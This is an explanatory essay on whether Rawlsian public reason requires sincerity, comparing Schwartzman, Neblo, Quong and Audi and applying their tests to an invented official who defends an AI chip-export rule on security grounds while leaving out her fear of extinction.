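# The sincerity requirement in public reason and covert justifications for AI policy

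## What public reason asks of people who make and support laws

Public reason is a standard for judging how people use political power. Its supporters think a government may impose a law only if all reasonable citizens could accept the reasons for it. A reason that meets this standard is also called a public reason. For example, "the water is polluted" is a public reason for closing a beach, but "God forbids bathing" is not. The idea has roots in Hobbes, Kant and Rousseau. Its modern form is largely the work of the American philosopher John Rawls, who set it out in *Political Liberalism* and revised it in a late essay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* entry also credits Jürgen Habermas and Gerald Gaus.

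People who accept the standard of public reason still disagree about whether the person offering a reason must be sincere. A legislator can give her fellow citizens a good public reason that she does not believe, that she believes but thinks is too weak to justify the law, or that had nothing to do with her vote. A sincerity requirement is a rule that people must believe the reasons they offer, though versions of the rule differ in what exactly they must believe.

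### Disagreement and coercion

Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, observes that people in free societies, who can think for themselves, come to hold different religions, moralities and philosophies, and that these differences last. He calls each of these a comprehensive doctrine, meaning a religious, moral or philosophical view of what matters in life as a whole. Catholicism is one, and so is utilitarianism, the doctrine that people should do whatever produces the most well-being. Rawls argues that a secular philosophy of the good life is just as unsuitable a basis for law as a religious creed, which contradicts the common opinion that sound secular arguments belong in lawmaking and religious ones do not.

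People can disagree in this way without being stupid or selfish. Rawls attributes the disagreement to what he calls the burdens of judgment, the ordinary difficulties of thinking well. Evidence is complicated and conflicting, and concepts are vague. People who agree about what matters can disagree about how much it matters, and each person weighs it in light of different life experiences.

Disagreement matters in lawmaking because law binds even the people who disagree with it. Nor do people choose to be subject to it. Rawls points out that they enter their society by birth and leave it by death. In a democracy, political power also belongs to all citizens jointly, as equals. A Catholic majority that made law on purely Catholic grounds would be using power it shares with other citizens for reasons they have no cause to accept.

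Rawls's example is Michael Servetus, whom Calvin wanted to burn at the stake. Servetus could understand Calvin's reasons, but he could not reasonably accept them as a free and equal citizen. Rawls draws a "criterion of reciprocity" from cases like this. It requires people who propose terms for living together to think it at least reasonable for others to accept those terms, as equals whom nobody has dominated or manipulated. Charles Larmore, another defender of public reason, bases it on respect. He holds that securing obedience by the threat of force alone treats people as objects and ignores their capacity to think about reasons.

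A law has public justification when every reasonable citizen has sufficient reason to accept it. This standard is weaker than actual consent, which no law gets from everyone. Reasonable citizens are those who will offer others fair terms and keep to them, so a racist's objection to a law against discrimination does not count. Critics such as Joseph Raz doubt that any version of this standard is stable. If it idealises citizens heavily, "what they could accept" turns into "what is right", but if it idealises them only lightly, hardly any law can meet it. Anyone persuaded by this objection will reject public reason itself, so the question of sincerity will not arise for them.

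### Legitimacy and the duty of civility

Rawls turns reciprocity into a test of legitimacy. According to his 1997 essay, people exercise political power properly only when they "sincerely believe" that the reasons they would offer for their action, if they stated them as government officials, are sufficient, and also reasonably think that other citizens might reasonably accept those reasons.

The first condition concerns the state of mind of whoever holds the power, and it already contains a sincerity requirement of some kind. The second concerns the other citizens. A reason is "sufficient" if it would justify the law without help from other reasons. Because the test is about the reasons a person "would offer", someone can pass or fail it without having said anything in public.

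An older wording of the principle, in *Political Liberalism*, does not require sincerity. Under that wording, as quoted in *Why not Extend Rawls' Public Reason Beyond Fundamental Issues?* (Marciel Pariente, 2020), political power is justifiable when people exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all citizens may reasonably be expected to endorse. A cabinet whose members did not believe their own public justifications could meet that test. They would find it harder to meet the later version, which Rawls applies both to the constitution and to the particular statutes made under it.

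Rawls's duty of civility requires judges, legislators, ministers and candidates to explain their positions on fundamental questions in terms of the political conception of justice they regard as most reasonable. A political conception is a set of principles for society's main institutions that a person can present without relying on any comprehensive doctrine. Rawls allows a family of such conceptions, all liberal. Ordinary citizens fulfil the duty by thinking as if they were legislators, asking which laws they would enact and for what reasons, and by repudiating officials who violate public reason. The duty is moral, not legal, because a legal duty of this kind would be incompatible with freedom of speech.

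The values that officials may appeal to are familiar. Rawls takes examples from the preamble to the United States Constitution, among them justice, domestic tranquillity, the general welfare and "the common defense". An argument from national defence is therefore about as safe a specimen of public reason as one could find, as far as its kind goes. (Whether a given argument of that kind is any good is another matter, and Rawls expects people to rely on evidence that is open to public view.)

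Citizens who argue only from public reasons can still disagree, and Rawls gives abortion as an example. He holds that the result of the vote still binds the losers, provided that officials, with the support of other reasonable citizens, "sincerely vote in accordance with the idea of public reason". This is the second place where he makes a law's legitimacy depend on sincerity.

### The political forum and the proviso

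Rawls confines the duty to what he calls the public political forum, where judges, government officials, candidates and campaign staff discuss political questions. The duty is strictest for judges. Churches, universities, scientific societies and private associations belong to the "background culture", where people may argue from whatever premises they like, and he leaves the media equally free. A bishop can therefore preach that the state should house the poor without giving a public reason, but a government minister who introduces a bill to that effect owes one, even if she got the idea from the sermon.

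Under what Rawls calls the proviso, people in the forum may bring a comprehensive doctrine into political debate at any time, provided that proper political reasons follow "in due course" and are sufficient to support whatever the doctrine was supposed to support. A legislator may tell the parable of the Good Samaritan in a debate on poor relief, but she must also give political reasons for the policy. Rawls thinks that the Abolitionists and the civil rights movement fulfilled the proviso, however religious their language, because their doctrines supported basic constitutional values and they made that connection themselves.

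Rawls asks whether the political reasons must be given on the same day or can come later, and who must give them. He answers neither question, because he thinks no set of rules could settle them in advance. But he does insist that people satisfy the proviso in good faith.

Rawls also advises, but does not require, citizens to disclose their doctrines in some disputes. When they fight over public money for church schools, each side may come to doubt the other's allegiance to the constitution, so he thinks it wise for both to explain how their doctrines support the basic political values. The proviso requires people who voice their doctrines to give political reasons as well, but it does not require people who give only political reasons to disclose their doctrines, so it cannot settle how much they may hold back.

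### Which laws need public reasons

Rawls limits the duty to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice. Constitutional essentials are the structure of government and citizens' basic rights and liberties, such as who may vote and which religions the state must tolerate. Matters of basic justice concern the distribution of income, wealth and opportunity, which constitutions mostly leave open. On other questions, he writes in *Political Liberalism*, citizens and legislators may vote according to their comprehensive views and "need not justify by public reason why they vote as they do".

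Quong (2004), in *The Scope of Public Reason*, calls this the narrow view and rejects it. On the broad view, which he prefers, public reason should govern, whenever possible, every political decision by which citizens exercise coercive power over one another. He considers three defences of the narrow view and finds none convincing: that fundamental questions have a special moral priority, that public reasons exist only at that fundamental level, and that public reason can give complete answers only if it does not apply to most legislation. Other critics doubt that anyone can draw Rawls's line, because almost everything a government does affects somebody's rights or share of resources, at least indirectly.

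Marciel Pariente, who also defends the broad view, compares it with the narrow view using the example of a new highway. On the narrow view, legislators may choose the route for non-public reasons. He supposes that only two routes are possible, one past the temple of the majority's religion and one past the temple of a minority's, and that the traffic will disturb the ceremonies at whichever temple it passes. The majority votes to spare its own temple. Although the procedure was correct and the constitution is sound, the only reason anyone can give the minority is that they were outnumbered, which is a weak justification. Marciel Pariente concludes that even the colour of traffic signs needs public justification, though he concedes that this looks implausible. He also suspects that Rawls took the narrow view mainly for tactical reasons. That is a guess, though Rawls did grant that it is "usually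 highly desirable" to settle political questions by public values.

The narrow and broad views differ on technical AI rules, such as one that requires a licence to export certain computer chips, or one that obliges companies to report their largest training runs (the computations that produce an AI model) to a ministry. Neither rule decides who may vote or worship, so on the narrow view an official could probably support either on purely religious grounds without owing anyone a public reason, though ordinary honesty would still bind her if she gave one. On the broad view she owes one, because the state will penalise firms that ignore the rule. It is hard to see which security measure would stay off Rawls's list if these rules were included on the ground that keeping the population alive protects every basic right at once. Anyone who thinks that public reason demands sincerity about chip licences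 has to more or less side with Quong, or else rely on Rawls's remark that his test of legitimacy applies to particular statutes.

### Shared reasons and separate reasons

Public reason theorists also disagree about whether a law, such as one that closes shops one day a week, needs the same justification for everybody.

On the consensus view, a law must rest on reasons that citizens share or can assess by shared standards. The closing law meets this requirement if, say, all reasonable citizens can recognise shop workers' need for rest as a reason for the law, and that reason is enough to support it.

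On the convergence view, a law can be justified even if citizens share no reason for it, as long as every reasonable citizen has a sufficient reason of her own to accept it. A Christian might accept a Sunday closing law because it protects the Sabbath, a trade unionist because it benefits workers, and someone who lives above a bakery because it gives him a quiet morning.

Rawls sides with the consensus view. He wants a basis of justification that citizens can share, and he says that giving each group its own justification does not provide one. Citizens who share that basis can still disagree, for instance by agreeing that rest and equal opportunity both count but not on which of them justifies the law. Billingham, in *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism*, defends the convergence view and describes how much the choice between the two changes people's duties. If justification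 requires consensus, people who advocate a law must supply public reasons for it, and must not support a law for which they have only non-public ones. If convergence is enough, neither duty holds in that simple form. A citizen may argue from scripture, because scripture may be what justifies the law to her, while her neighbours have their own grounds.

### An official and a rule on chips

Suppose an official supports a rule restricting advanced chips because of an existential concern, the belief that advanced AI could end humanity. In public she argues only that a rival power would use the chips in its armed forces. This is a security reason, which appeals to the common defence. She may think it strong, weak or false, and those are different cases. She deliberately doesn't mention extinction, which makes her public case a covert justification, one that intentionally omits the consideration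 that decided its author. Whether her fear could itself serve as a public reason is a separate question, which depends partly on Rawls's limits on disputed science. Has she given her fellow citizens what she owes them by offering a reason of a kind they can accept?

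## What a person must believe about the reasons she gives

The answer depends on what the official must believe about the security reason she offers. Philosophers have proposed requirements that range from not saying things she thinks are false to disclosing everything that influenced her decision. The stricter requirements mostly include the milder ones, but the ordering is rough because some concern the strength of the reason and others concern its effect on the speaker.

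### Saying what one believes

*Judicial Sincerity* (Schwartzman 2008) gives the simplest definition, on which a person is sincere in saying something if and only if she intends to say it and believes it. The intention condition deals with slips of the tongue. Schwartzman imagines someone who thinks Justice X is always right and Justice Y always wrong, but who mixes up their names in a heated argument. She says something she does not believe, but she is not insincere, because she did not mean to say it.

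A person can be sincere in this sense without being certain. The philosopher Stuart Hampshire used "sincerity" to mean singleness of mind, or belief without reservation or inner conflict. Schwartzman sets that idea aside because it concerns how firmly a person holds a belief, while he is asking whether what she says matches what she believes. A minister who is fairly confident that a rival army would use particular chips can sincerely say that it probably would.

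In her introduction to Baiasu and Loriaux's *Sincerity in Politics and International Relations* (2017), Loriaux writes that sincere people may keep secrets and withhold information, as long as they mean what they say. But she also counts it as untruthful to deliberately conceal part of a situation to gain control over what others believe and do. Schwartzman's definition is more lenient. He retells the story of St Athanasius, who was rowing on a river when his persecutors came the other way and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he replied, and rowed past them. Athanasius was sincere by Schwartzman's definition, since he said nothing he thought false, but it is hard to see how he could meet Loriaux's standard. An official whose covert justification contains only true statements raises the same difficulty.

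What a speaker must believe also depends on what she claims. "These chips could guide missiles" is a claim of fact, and an official can believe it without believing that it justifies anything. "The danger from missiles justifies this rule" is a claim about how strong a reason is. The remaining versions of the sincerity requirement mostly concern claims of this second kind.

The least demanding account comes from Neblo (2014), in *Motive Matters*, a draft paper on insincerity in Rawls's theory. What Neblo calls a weak sincerity constraint requires a speaker to sincerely believe that her public reasons do not depend on any comprehensive doctrine, that others would reasonably recognise this, and that a person could reasonably give the reasons significant weight. She does not have to give them that weight herself, so an official who privately thinks the military danger trivial may cite it, provided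 she thinks a reasonable colleague could find it serious.

Neblo thinks that most of what Rawls writes about the duty of civility requires only something like the belief that somebody else might take one's reasons seriously. That reading fits some passages better than others. Rawls's 1997 test of legitimacy requires people to believe that their reasons are sufficient, which is a much stronger demand.

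### Believing that the reason is enough

Schwartzman's principle for judges, which resembles Rawls's test, holds that a court's decision is legitimate only if the judge believes that some reason is sufficient to justify it and discloses that reason to the people the decision governs. The principle does not require that the reason actually be sufficient. A judge who sincerely believes a mistaken argument can therefore meet it, whereas a judge who justifies a decision with an excellent argument that he thinks worthless is insincere.

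As Schwartzman first states the principle, a judge could give one reason he thinks sufficient and add several he does not believe. To close this gap, Schwartzman adds that judges may assert only reasons they believe sufficient. They may discuss weaker considerations, but may not offer them as their own grounds. Taken literally, this requirement makes cumulative arguments difficult to offer. Someone may think that espionage, terrorism and military rivalry together justify a rule, although none of them would do so alone. Presumably she may present the three as a single reason, as long as she does not imply that any one of them is sufficient.

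A sufficient reason does not have to be the best one. Schwartzman describes an appeals court judge who believes that either of two legal reasons would justify the decision. The judge prefers one because it would extend the law in a direction he likes, but his colleagues think it legally incorrect, so he writes a unanimous opinion that gives only the other. Schwartzman considers the judge sincere. Schwartzman has some sympathy for the objection that judges should always give their best justification, but replies that such a duty would rule out principled compromises like this one.

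Schwartzman has also discussed a real case, according to a transcript from the University of Virginia School of Law. In 1978 Justice Lewis Powell joined Justice Harry Blackmun's opinion in *Frank Lyon Company*, a tax case whose outcome Powell agreed with. Powell may have accepted the reasoning and disliked only the style. He may have thought the reasoning sufficient but would have written the opinion on some other ground. Or he may have rejected the reasoning and signed because he wanted Blackmun's support in *Bakke*, the case about affirmative action in university admissions. Under Schwartzman's principle, Powell acted wrongly only if he rejected the reasoning, and nobody could tell from his signature whether he did.

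*Judicial Sincerity* is about judges, but Schwartzman later argued that citizens and public officials are also obliged to be sincere when they justify their actions to others. His law school's profile, *Micah J. Schwartzman*, summarises the 2011 and 2012 articles in which he makes this argument.

Quong's requirement also covers what the speaker believes about her listener. In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), he sets out a "principle of justificatory sincerity" with three conditions for a citizen who endorses a law and argues for it to another citizen. She must reasonably believe that she is justified in endorsing the law. She must reasonably believe that the other citizen is justified in endorsing it too. And she may offer him only arguments that she reasonably believes he would be justified in accepting.

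The word "reasonably" makes this stricter than a test of belief alone, since a belief that someone formed carelessly will not do. The conditions can also come apart. An official who is convinced that her rule is right, but who thinks the security argument for it so poor that nobody ought to accept it, meets the condition about her own endorsement and breaks the one about arguments. (Quong uses the principle mainly against the convergence view.)

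### When other reasons change the decision

A speaker can believe that a reason is enough to justify a law and still prefer another law for that same reason. Neblo's strong sincerity constraint addresses this by requiring her to believe that the reasons she offers are the "strongest known coherent subset of reasons" among all the public reasons.

He then turns the constraint into a counterfactual test. The speaker sets her comprehensive doctrine aside and judges the question again. If she reaches a different answer, she must act on the new answer, even if she sincerely believes that a reasonable person could defend her original one using public reasons alone.

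Neblo's example is a man who opposes affirmative action because he dislikes black people. Without that dislike, he would not oppose it, or would oppose it less strongly. Reasonable people can oppose affirmative action, so he can satisfy the weak constraint by giving respectable arguments. He fails the counterfactual test because his position depends on his dislike.

The racist fails the strong constraint because his public reasons did not settle the matter, not because his dislike is ugly. A devout citizen whose sincere and reasonable faith tips the balance fails for the same reason, and Neblo suspects that this is one reason why Rawls avoided a strong constraint. This is a serious drawback, since many people who accept the standard of public reason would be unhappy with a test that puts the devout citizen and the racist in the same category, even in this limited sense.

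Neblo exempts decisions that have more than one sufficient basis from the test. If a majority is sincerely committed to public arguments that support a policy, and also holds other views that lead to the same conclusion, he thinks that leaving out those other views expresses a kind of respect. The test therefore does not require people to disclose all their reasons. Neblo applies it chiefly to collective decisions that would have gone the other way if everyone had relied on arguments they sincerely accepted. He suggests that for moral purposes it might also apply to each person separately, which is the form an official needs to judge her own conduct.

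Neblo also wants people to be consistent, since one can learn little about a person from a single argument. He imagines a farmer who opposes many federal programmes because he thinks the government should not micromanage the economy, but supports ethanol subsidies, including his own, because he thinks the environment is too important to leave to markets. The two positions are compatible, but similar arguments could probably be made for the programmes he opposes, and an observer would want to know why he makes an exception only for the one that pays him.

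### Whether the reason must also be a motive

A person can believe that a reason justifies a law even if that reason isn't what led her to support it. Suppose a town councillor campaigns for a lower speed limit because a car injured her son. In public she cites the injury figures for the whole town, and she believes that they justify the limit. She is sincere in giving the figures as a reason, even though her son's accident prompted the campaign.

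Schwartzman's judge is in a similar position, since he based his opinion on a ground he believed sufficient but did not prefer. In *Against the Asymmetric Convergence Model of Public Justification*, Boettcher (2015) makes the general point that sincere justifications "need not be motivationally primary". He credits Schwartzman's 2011 article with the fuller discussion.

The American philosopher Robert Audi asks for more in *The Separation of Church and State and the Obligations of Citizenship* (1989), where he proposes two principles for anyone who advocates a law that restricts people's conduct. The principle of secular rationale requires her to have, and be willing to offer, "adequate secular reason" for the law, meaning a non-religious reason that suffices to justify it. The principle of secular motivation requires that an adequate secular reason also motivate her. She may have religious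 motives too, as long as some secular reason is strong enough that she would act on it even if her other reasons disappeared. Both principles are moral obligations that other obligations can outweigh, and Audi does not propose to make either into law.

Audi's "secular" is broader than "public" because it includes secular comprehensive doctrines such as utilitarianism. Someone who wants a motive requirement for public reason has to replace "secular" with "public" and require that a sufficient public reason be enough to motivate the speaker.

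Audi's requirement would still differ from Neblo's counterfactual test. A legislator might judge, on public grounds alone, that a prison reform bill is the best one available, but need her faith to find the energy to sponsor it. She passes Neblo's test because her judgment stands when she sets her faith aside, but she fails Audi's because the public grounds alone would not have moved her to act.

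Audi argues that someone who offers reasons that do not move her is using them to get other people to do what she wants, which seems manipulative. He also finds this disrespectful, because she pacifies her fellow citizens instead of treating them as partners, and he expects agreements reached this way to be accidental and unstable. The charge of manipulation is persuasive when the speaker thinks her reasons are bad, but a requirement to believe them sufficient already forbids her from offering such reasons. Audi needs to show what is wrong with a speaker who believes her reasons are sufficient but is not moved by them.

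Critics call Audi's motive principle untenable because whether a law is publicly justified depends on the reasons for and against it, not on its advocates' motives. Suppose that sound secular arguments justify a law requiring a 24-hour wait before a non-urgent late abortion. A citizen believes those arguments and offers them, but her motive is religious, and she would support the law even if the secular arguments failed. The principle would require her to stay silent even though the law is justified.

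This objection succeeds against anyone who thinks a law is justified only if its supporters have good motives. It is less effective against Audi if he is describing how a conscientious citizen behaves, since a law can be justified even when one of its supporters behaves badly. The critics' better example is a citizen who openly admits her religious motive and promises that, if others refute her secular arguments, she will find new ones or give up the cause. It is hard to call her manipulative, but her promise to give up the cause makes her support depend on secular reasons, so she is closer to meeting Audi's standard than the critics suggest.

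The critics also point out that people are poor judges of their own motives. To comply, a citizen would have to list her significant reasons for each option and work out which would move her if she had no others. Audi answers that people who are bad at this have all the more need to try. The critics accept that trying is admirable but deny that anyone can have a duty to succeed. They seem to be right, since most people can say whether they think an argument is good, but far fewer can reliably say whether they would have acted on it alone.

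A milder proposal would let people offer reasons that do not motivate them, provided they say so. The critics reply that this would encourage people with awkward motives to misrepresent those motives, and that listeners could rarely check.

### Candour

The proposal that people admit their motives shifts the requirement from sincerity to disclosure. Schwartzman distinguishes two duties that are mixed together in what lawyers call "candor". The first is to give enough information to avoid knowingly misleading others about a decision. St Athanasius broke this duty, although everything he said was true. The second, which is candor in the full sense, is to disclose everything one believes relevant to the decision.

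Schwartzman thinks the judge who left out his favourite reason meets the duty not to mislead, because the omission does not misinform anyone about the basis of the court's judgment. The judge is not fully candid, but Schwartzman does not blame him for this. He thinks judges have done their duty once they have sincerely given a sufficient reason, so complete candour "would at most be supererogatory", meaning good but not obligatory. Schwartzman also doubts that full disclosure is possible. A judge who tried might also feel free to publish his low opinion of his colleagues' intelligence, because it shows how strongly he holds his view.

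Schwartzman does see some value in disclosing more reasons, because other people can then examine them. His verdict on the judge also depends on the fact that the judge thinks the published reason fully supports his decision. The example is harder to apply to someone whose published reason supports a different decision better than the one she made.

### An invented example

In this example, which uses invented figures, an official can choose between two rules on chip exports or leave exports unrestricted. The wide rule requires a licence for all exports of advanced chips, and the narrow rule requires one only for exports to buyers with military ties. She rates each rule's benefits and costs on a common scale, where having no rule scores zero. The example assumes that security benefits and costs are public reasons but existential concerns are not.

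| Rule | Security benefit | Existential benefit | Cost | Net, security only | Net, all reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 12 | 30 | 10 | 2 | 32 |
| Narrow | 10 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 11 |

On security alone, the wide rule is better than no rule, since its benefit of 12 exceeds its cost of 10. But the narrow rule is better still, with a net value of 6 against 2, because moving from the narrow rule to the wide one would add 2 points of security for 6 points of cost. She supports the wide rule because, when she counts everything, it scores 32 to the narrow rule's 11.

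In public she states only that the security benefits of the wide rule outweigh its costs. She believes this, and the claim needs no help from her fear of extinction, so she passes the sufficiency test. She fails Neblo's counterfactual test, because she would choose the narrow rule if she set that fear aside. (Neblo wrote the test for comprehensive doctrines. Existential concern takes their place here only because of the assumption that it is not a public reason.)

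She passes the sufficiency test only if the wide rule is compared with no rule at all. If a sufficient reason had to justify the wide rule against every available alternative, she would fail that test too. Schwartzman's wording allows both readings. He does not require the best possible reasons, but he does require reasons that can show the decision is correct, and the wide rule might be the incorrect choice even if it is better than no rule. In a real debate, an opponent would soon ask why the narrow rule would not be enough, and the official would have no public answer that she believed.

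Suppose she rates the wide rule's security benefit at 6 and leaves the other figures alone. On security alone, the rule's net value is minus 4, which is worse than having no rule. On all reasons it scores 26, still well ahead of 11, so she still wants it. Security is no longer sufficient on either reading, and she fails the counterfactual test as before. If she repeats that the security benefits outweigh the costs, she is also insincere by Schwartzman's basic definition, because she does not believe it. She could still truthfully say that the rule would make the country somewhat safer. She could even meet Neblo's weak constraint if she thought a reasonable colleague might put the benefit at 12.

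With the other figures fixed, the wide rule's security benefit must exceed 10 for her to pass the sufficiency test. It must exceed 16 for her to pass the counterfactual test too, because the wide rule beats the narrow one on security alone only above that level. If the benefit is between 10 and 16, she has a sufficient public reason for the wide rule but would not choose it on public reasons alone.

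Audi's motive requirement, adapted to public reasons, is harder to apply, because the figures show her judgments but not her motives. If she always acts on her judgments, security alone would lead her to support the wide rule when it is the only bill before parliament, and to abandon it when the narrow rule is also available. She is not fully candid in any of these cases, because she leaves out the largest benefit she sees.

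If existential concerns did count as public reasons, she would still weigh them after setting her comprehensive doctrine aside. She would still choose the wide rule and so pass the counterfactual test. But she would probably still fail Neblo's strong constraint as he first states it, because security alone would not be the strongest set of public reasons she could offer.

| Version | Source | What it tests |
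|---|---|---|
| Basic sincerity | Schwartzman | Whether she intends to say what she says, and believes it |
| Weak constraint | Neblo | Whether she believes that her reasons are public, that others would reasonably see them as such, and that someone could reasonably give them significant weight |
| Sufficiency | Schwartzman | Whether she believes that the reason she states would justify the law without help |
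| Justificatory sincerity | Quong | Whether she reasonably believes that she and her listener are both justified in endorsing the law, and that he would be justified in accepting her arguments |
| Strong constraint | Neblo | Whether she believes that she is offering the strongest coherent set of public reasons |
| Counterfactual test | Neblo | Whether she would make the same choice if she set her comprehensive doctrine aside |
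| Secular rationale | Audi | Whether she has, and is willing to offer, a secular reason that justifies the law |
| Secular motivation | Audi | Whether such a reason would be enough to move her |
| Duty not to mislead | Schwartzman | Whether she discloses enough to avoid knowingly misleading others about the decision |
| Full candour | Schwartzman, who denies that it is a duty | Whether she discloses everything she believes relevant |

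## Why sincerity might be required, and why it might not

A sincerity requirement needs a defence, because a speaker's belief in a sound argument does not obviously make the argument better. If certain chips can guide missiles, that is true whether or not the minister who says so believes it. Philosophers who defend the requirement appeal to the respect citizens owe one another, the way public debate exposes mistakes, and the trust that keeps people complying with shared rules.

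All these defences count against a speaker who gives a reason she thinks false or worthless, but only some count against a speaker who gives a true reason she believes and leaves out the consideration that persuaded her. The second case is harder and probably more common, since most officials can find a true reason to give.

### Respect

Quong starts from the fact that people who argue for a law are proposing to force it on others. If those others are free and equal citizens, the speaker owes them a justification, and getting someone to agree to a law is not the same as justifying it to him. A speaker who offers an argument that she thinks her listener would be wrong to accept is only trying to get his agreement, not to justify the law to him. Quong regards this as manipulation and as a failure of the respect he calls civic friendship.

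Tyndal (2019), in *Public Reason, Non-Public Reasons, and the Accessibility Requirement*, objects that proposing a law is different from demanding that people obey it. A citizen who argues for a bill coerces nobody. She tells others what she finds convincing, and they can reject it. If they lack sufficient reason to accept the law, it is not publicly justified, however she argues for it. Tyndal thinks that arguments most listeners cannot accept may still do some good, because people who share the speaker's outlook may discover a reason to support the bill, and others may show her that she has reasoned badly.

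This is a good defence of someone who argues openly from her own doctrine, but not of a speaker who knows that her argument is bad. In Tyndal's example, Ari keeps telling Sky that Sky's own beliefs support a policy, even though Ari knows that those beliefs are poorly formed and that the policy does not follow from them. Tyndal agrees that Ari sees Sky merely as someone "to be persuaded by any means necessary". Tyndal's objection therefore weakens Quong's further claim that only shared reasons show respect, but not the case against manipulation. He also limits his argument to citizens who hold no office. A minister who proposes a rule will often be the person who enforces it, so the distinction between proposing and demanding gives her less protection.

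An official who believes her security reason is true and sufficient does not share Ari's fault, even if fear of extinction first got her interested in chips. Quong's argument therefore does not seem to condemn her.

Neblo draws a stricter conclusion from respect. Most contemporary liberals, he argues, claim only that democratic procedures are fair, not that they find the right answer. But drawing lots is also fair, and so is a majority vote in which nobody has to give public reasons. Liberals therefore need another justification for preferring public reason, and they usually say that it lets citizens express respect for one another. That justification fails if the stated reasons did not settle the decision. Neblo cannot see what respect a majority shows him by imposing its will "via polite lies", which he calls "a gratuitous form of disrespect".

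Neblo's complaint, like his counterfactual test, applies to a speaker who gives a true but partial reason only if her decision depended on what she left out. It does not apply to someone who dislikes a group but supports a policy that helps it because she thinks public reasons require her to. She hides her dislike, but she has also let public reasons overrule it, and Neblo thinks letting them do so expresses respect.

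In *Deliberation without sincerity*, Bistagnino raises a different problem. Schwartzman also appeals to respect, but he approves of reasoning from conjecture, in which a person argues that someone else's beliefs, which she does not share, support a conclusion. If that is respectful, Bistagnino argues, respect cannot always require people to argue from reasons they believe. The natural reply is that a speaker who says she is borrowing her listener's premises asserts only that the conclusion follows from them, and she does believe that. Schwartzman has defended conjecture against the charge of insincerity.

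### Correcting mistakes

In his 2011 article, Schwartzman also argues that sincerity improves decisions. In the passage that Bistagnino quotes from it, he extends his principle for judges to anyone who advocates a proposal. People who publicly state the reason they think sufficient expose it to criticism from others who know more or have spotted a flaw. A good criticism gives a speaker cause to change her mind if she relies on the reason she stated, but only cause to choose another reason if she picked it for its appeal to the audience. Once everyone expects others to argue insincerely, people have little reason to listen. Schwartzman writes that the epistemic value of deliberation, its usefulness for finding out what is true, is then "diminished if not all together extinguished".

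Neblo describes a debate of this kind in the United States Congress. He says that Democrats from Michigan, Maryland and Pennsylvania gave in to pressure from industry and unions and opposed fuel-efficiency standards, arguing that lighter cars would be less safe. People in a heavy vehicle are less likely to die in any given crash, but a heavy vehicle takes longer to stop, so it is more likely to crash, and it is much more likely to kill the people in the other car. Neblo claims Congress knew that deaths would fall as the average car got lighter. If he is right, colleagues who explained the full figures to these members would have been wasting their time, because safety was not the members' reason for opposing the standards. Neblo's draft gives no source for the safety figures or the members' motives, so the story is more an illustration than evidence.

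Bistagnino asks why we should allow only sincere reasons in debate if its purpose is to test positions. Any reason might help test them, whether or not the speaker believes it. A lobbyist paid by an industry to attack a bill may find a real flaw in it, and a student assigned a side may make a good point that she does not believe.

This objection seems right about arguments that listeners can check for themselves, but it is much weaker when they have to take the speaker's word for something. An official who says that a rival army is buying certain chips may be relying on intelligence she cannot publish. In that case, her belief is a large part of her listeners' evidence, and if she does not believe what she says, they would have been better off had she said nothing.

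Nobody knows how much insincerity there is in public debate. Bistagnino quotes a 2010 article by André Bächtiger and colleagues, including Neblo, who say that researchers have studied sincerity less well than any other criterion of good deliberation because it is the hardest to grasp. She also criticises the philosopher Joshua Cohen for suggesting that giving reasons will itself make people more sincere, which she calls an unsupported empirical claim. Anyone who hopes that insincerity will decline on its own is relying on Cohen's suggestion, but the argument from deliberation does not depend on it.

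A true but partial reason is harder to defend here than under Quong's argument from respect. Suppose the official's fear of extinction rests on a mistake about how AI systems behave. If she talks only about missiles, everything she says is sincere, but nobody can point out the mistake in the belief that led to her decision.

Schwartzman does not require her to state that belief, since he asks for only one sufficient reason. But if debate corrects errors in the reasons people state, it should correct more errors when they state more of their reasons, so it is hard to see why his argument would require only one. He could reply that an error in an unstated reason does no harm if the stated reason justifies the law anyway. That reply works when security supports the rule she chose, but not when security supports only a narrower rule and her untested fear led her to choose the wide one.

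### Trusting that others comply

Many people will follow a rule that disadvantages them, provided they think most others are following it too. A citizen who votes on public reasons may have to give up laws that her own doctrine favours, so she will want some assurance that her neighbours are making the same sacrifice. Rawls expects public argument to provide this assurance, since citizens who hear one another appeal to shared political values can see that the others accept those values.

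Neblo thinks that unchecked insincerity destroys this assurance. He compares this to the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by adding animals to a shared pasture, but together they ruin it. Everyone gains from a society where the majority cannot impose its religion. But each citizen would do even better if everyone else followed public reason while she voted according to her own doctrine and hid this behind acceptable arguments. She can nearly always find such arguments, because reasonable people disagree about almost every issue that reaches the national agenda. If enough citizens vote this way, public reason no longer restrains anyone.

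Neblo likens these citizens to tax cheats and draft dodgers but notes that they are harder to deal with. Governments can check tax returns but have no comparable way to check motives. A person can also talk herself into believing her own excuses, so she may not know that she is cheating.

His most striking example comes from Alabama. To keep black citizens from voting, delegates to the state's 1901 constitutional convention permanently took the vote from people convicted of certain crimes. They said openly that they wanted white supremacy. The Supreme Court struck the provision down in 1985. Soon afterwards, Neblo writes, the legislature debated similar measures, this time giving only publicly acceptable reasons. Even more people then lost the vote, and he says close to 40 per cent of black men in Alabama will never vote again. He attributes the increase partly to harsher drug laws and admits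 that race may have played no significant role in the later debate, though he is "extremely dubious". The example can't establish what the later legislators were thinking, but it suggests that a legislature can drop an unacceptable reason and keep much the same law.

People cannot see one another's motives, so it is unclear how a rule about motives could reassure anybody. Neblo himself supplies some evidence for this objection. He quotes the researcher Kathleen McGraw, who concluded that people are bad at detecting deception, that news media remove the non-verbal cues that would help them, and that politicians avoid calling each other liars. He also grants that an accusation of insincerity can itself be insincere.

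Neblo again replies with a comparison to taxes. Citing Margaret Levi's research, he says that the American tax authority's scrutiny is too light to explain why so many people pay. In his account, they pay because they think it is their duty, as long as they can reasonably expect most others to pay too, and modest enforcement maintains that expectation. For politics, he suggests stronger party discipline, journalists who notice when politicians switch rationales, and voters who can tell a mere personal attack from a fair question about a politician's sincerity. He has no evidence that these would work, but the tax comparison does show that enforcement can be useful without catching everybody.

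On this argument, an official who leaves out her fear of extinction does nothing wrong if she passes the counterfactual test, because she has accepted the restraint she expects of others. If she fails it, she has made an exception for herself, which is wrong even if everything she said was true.

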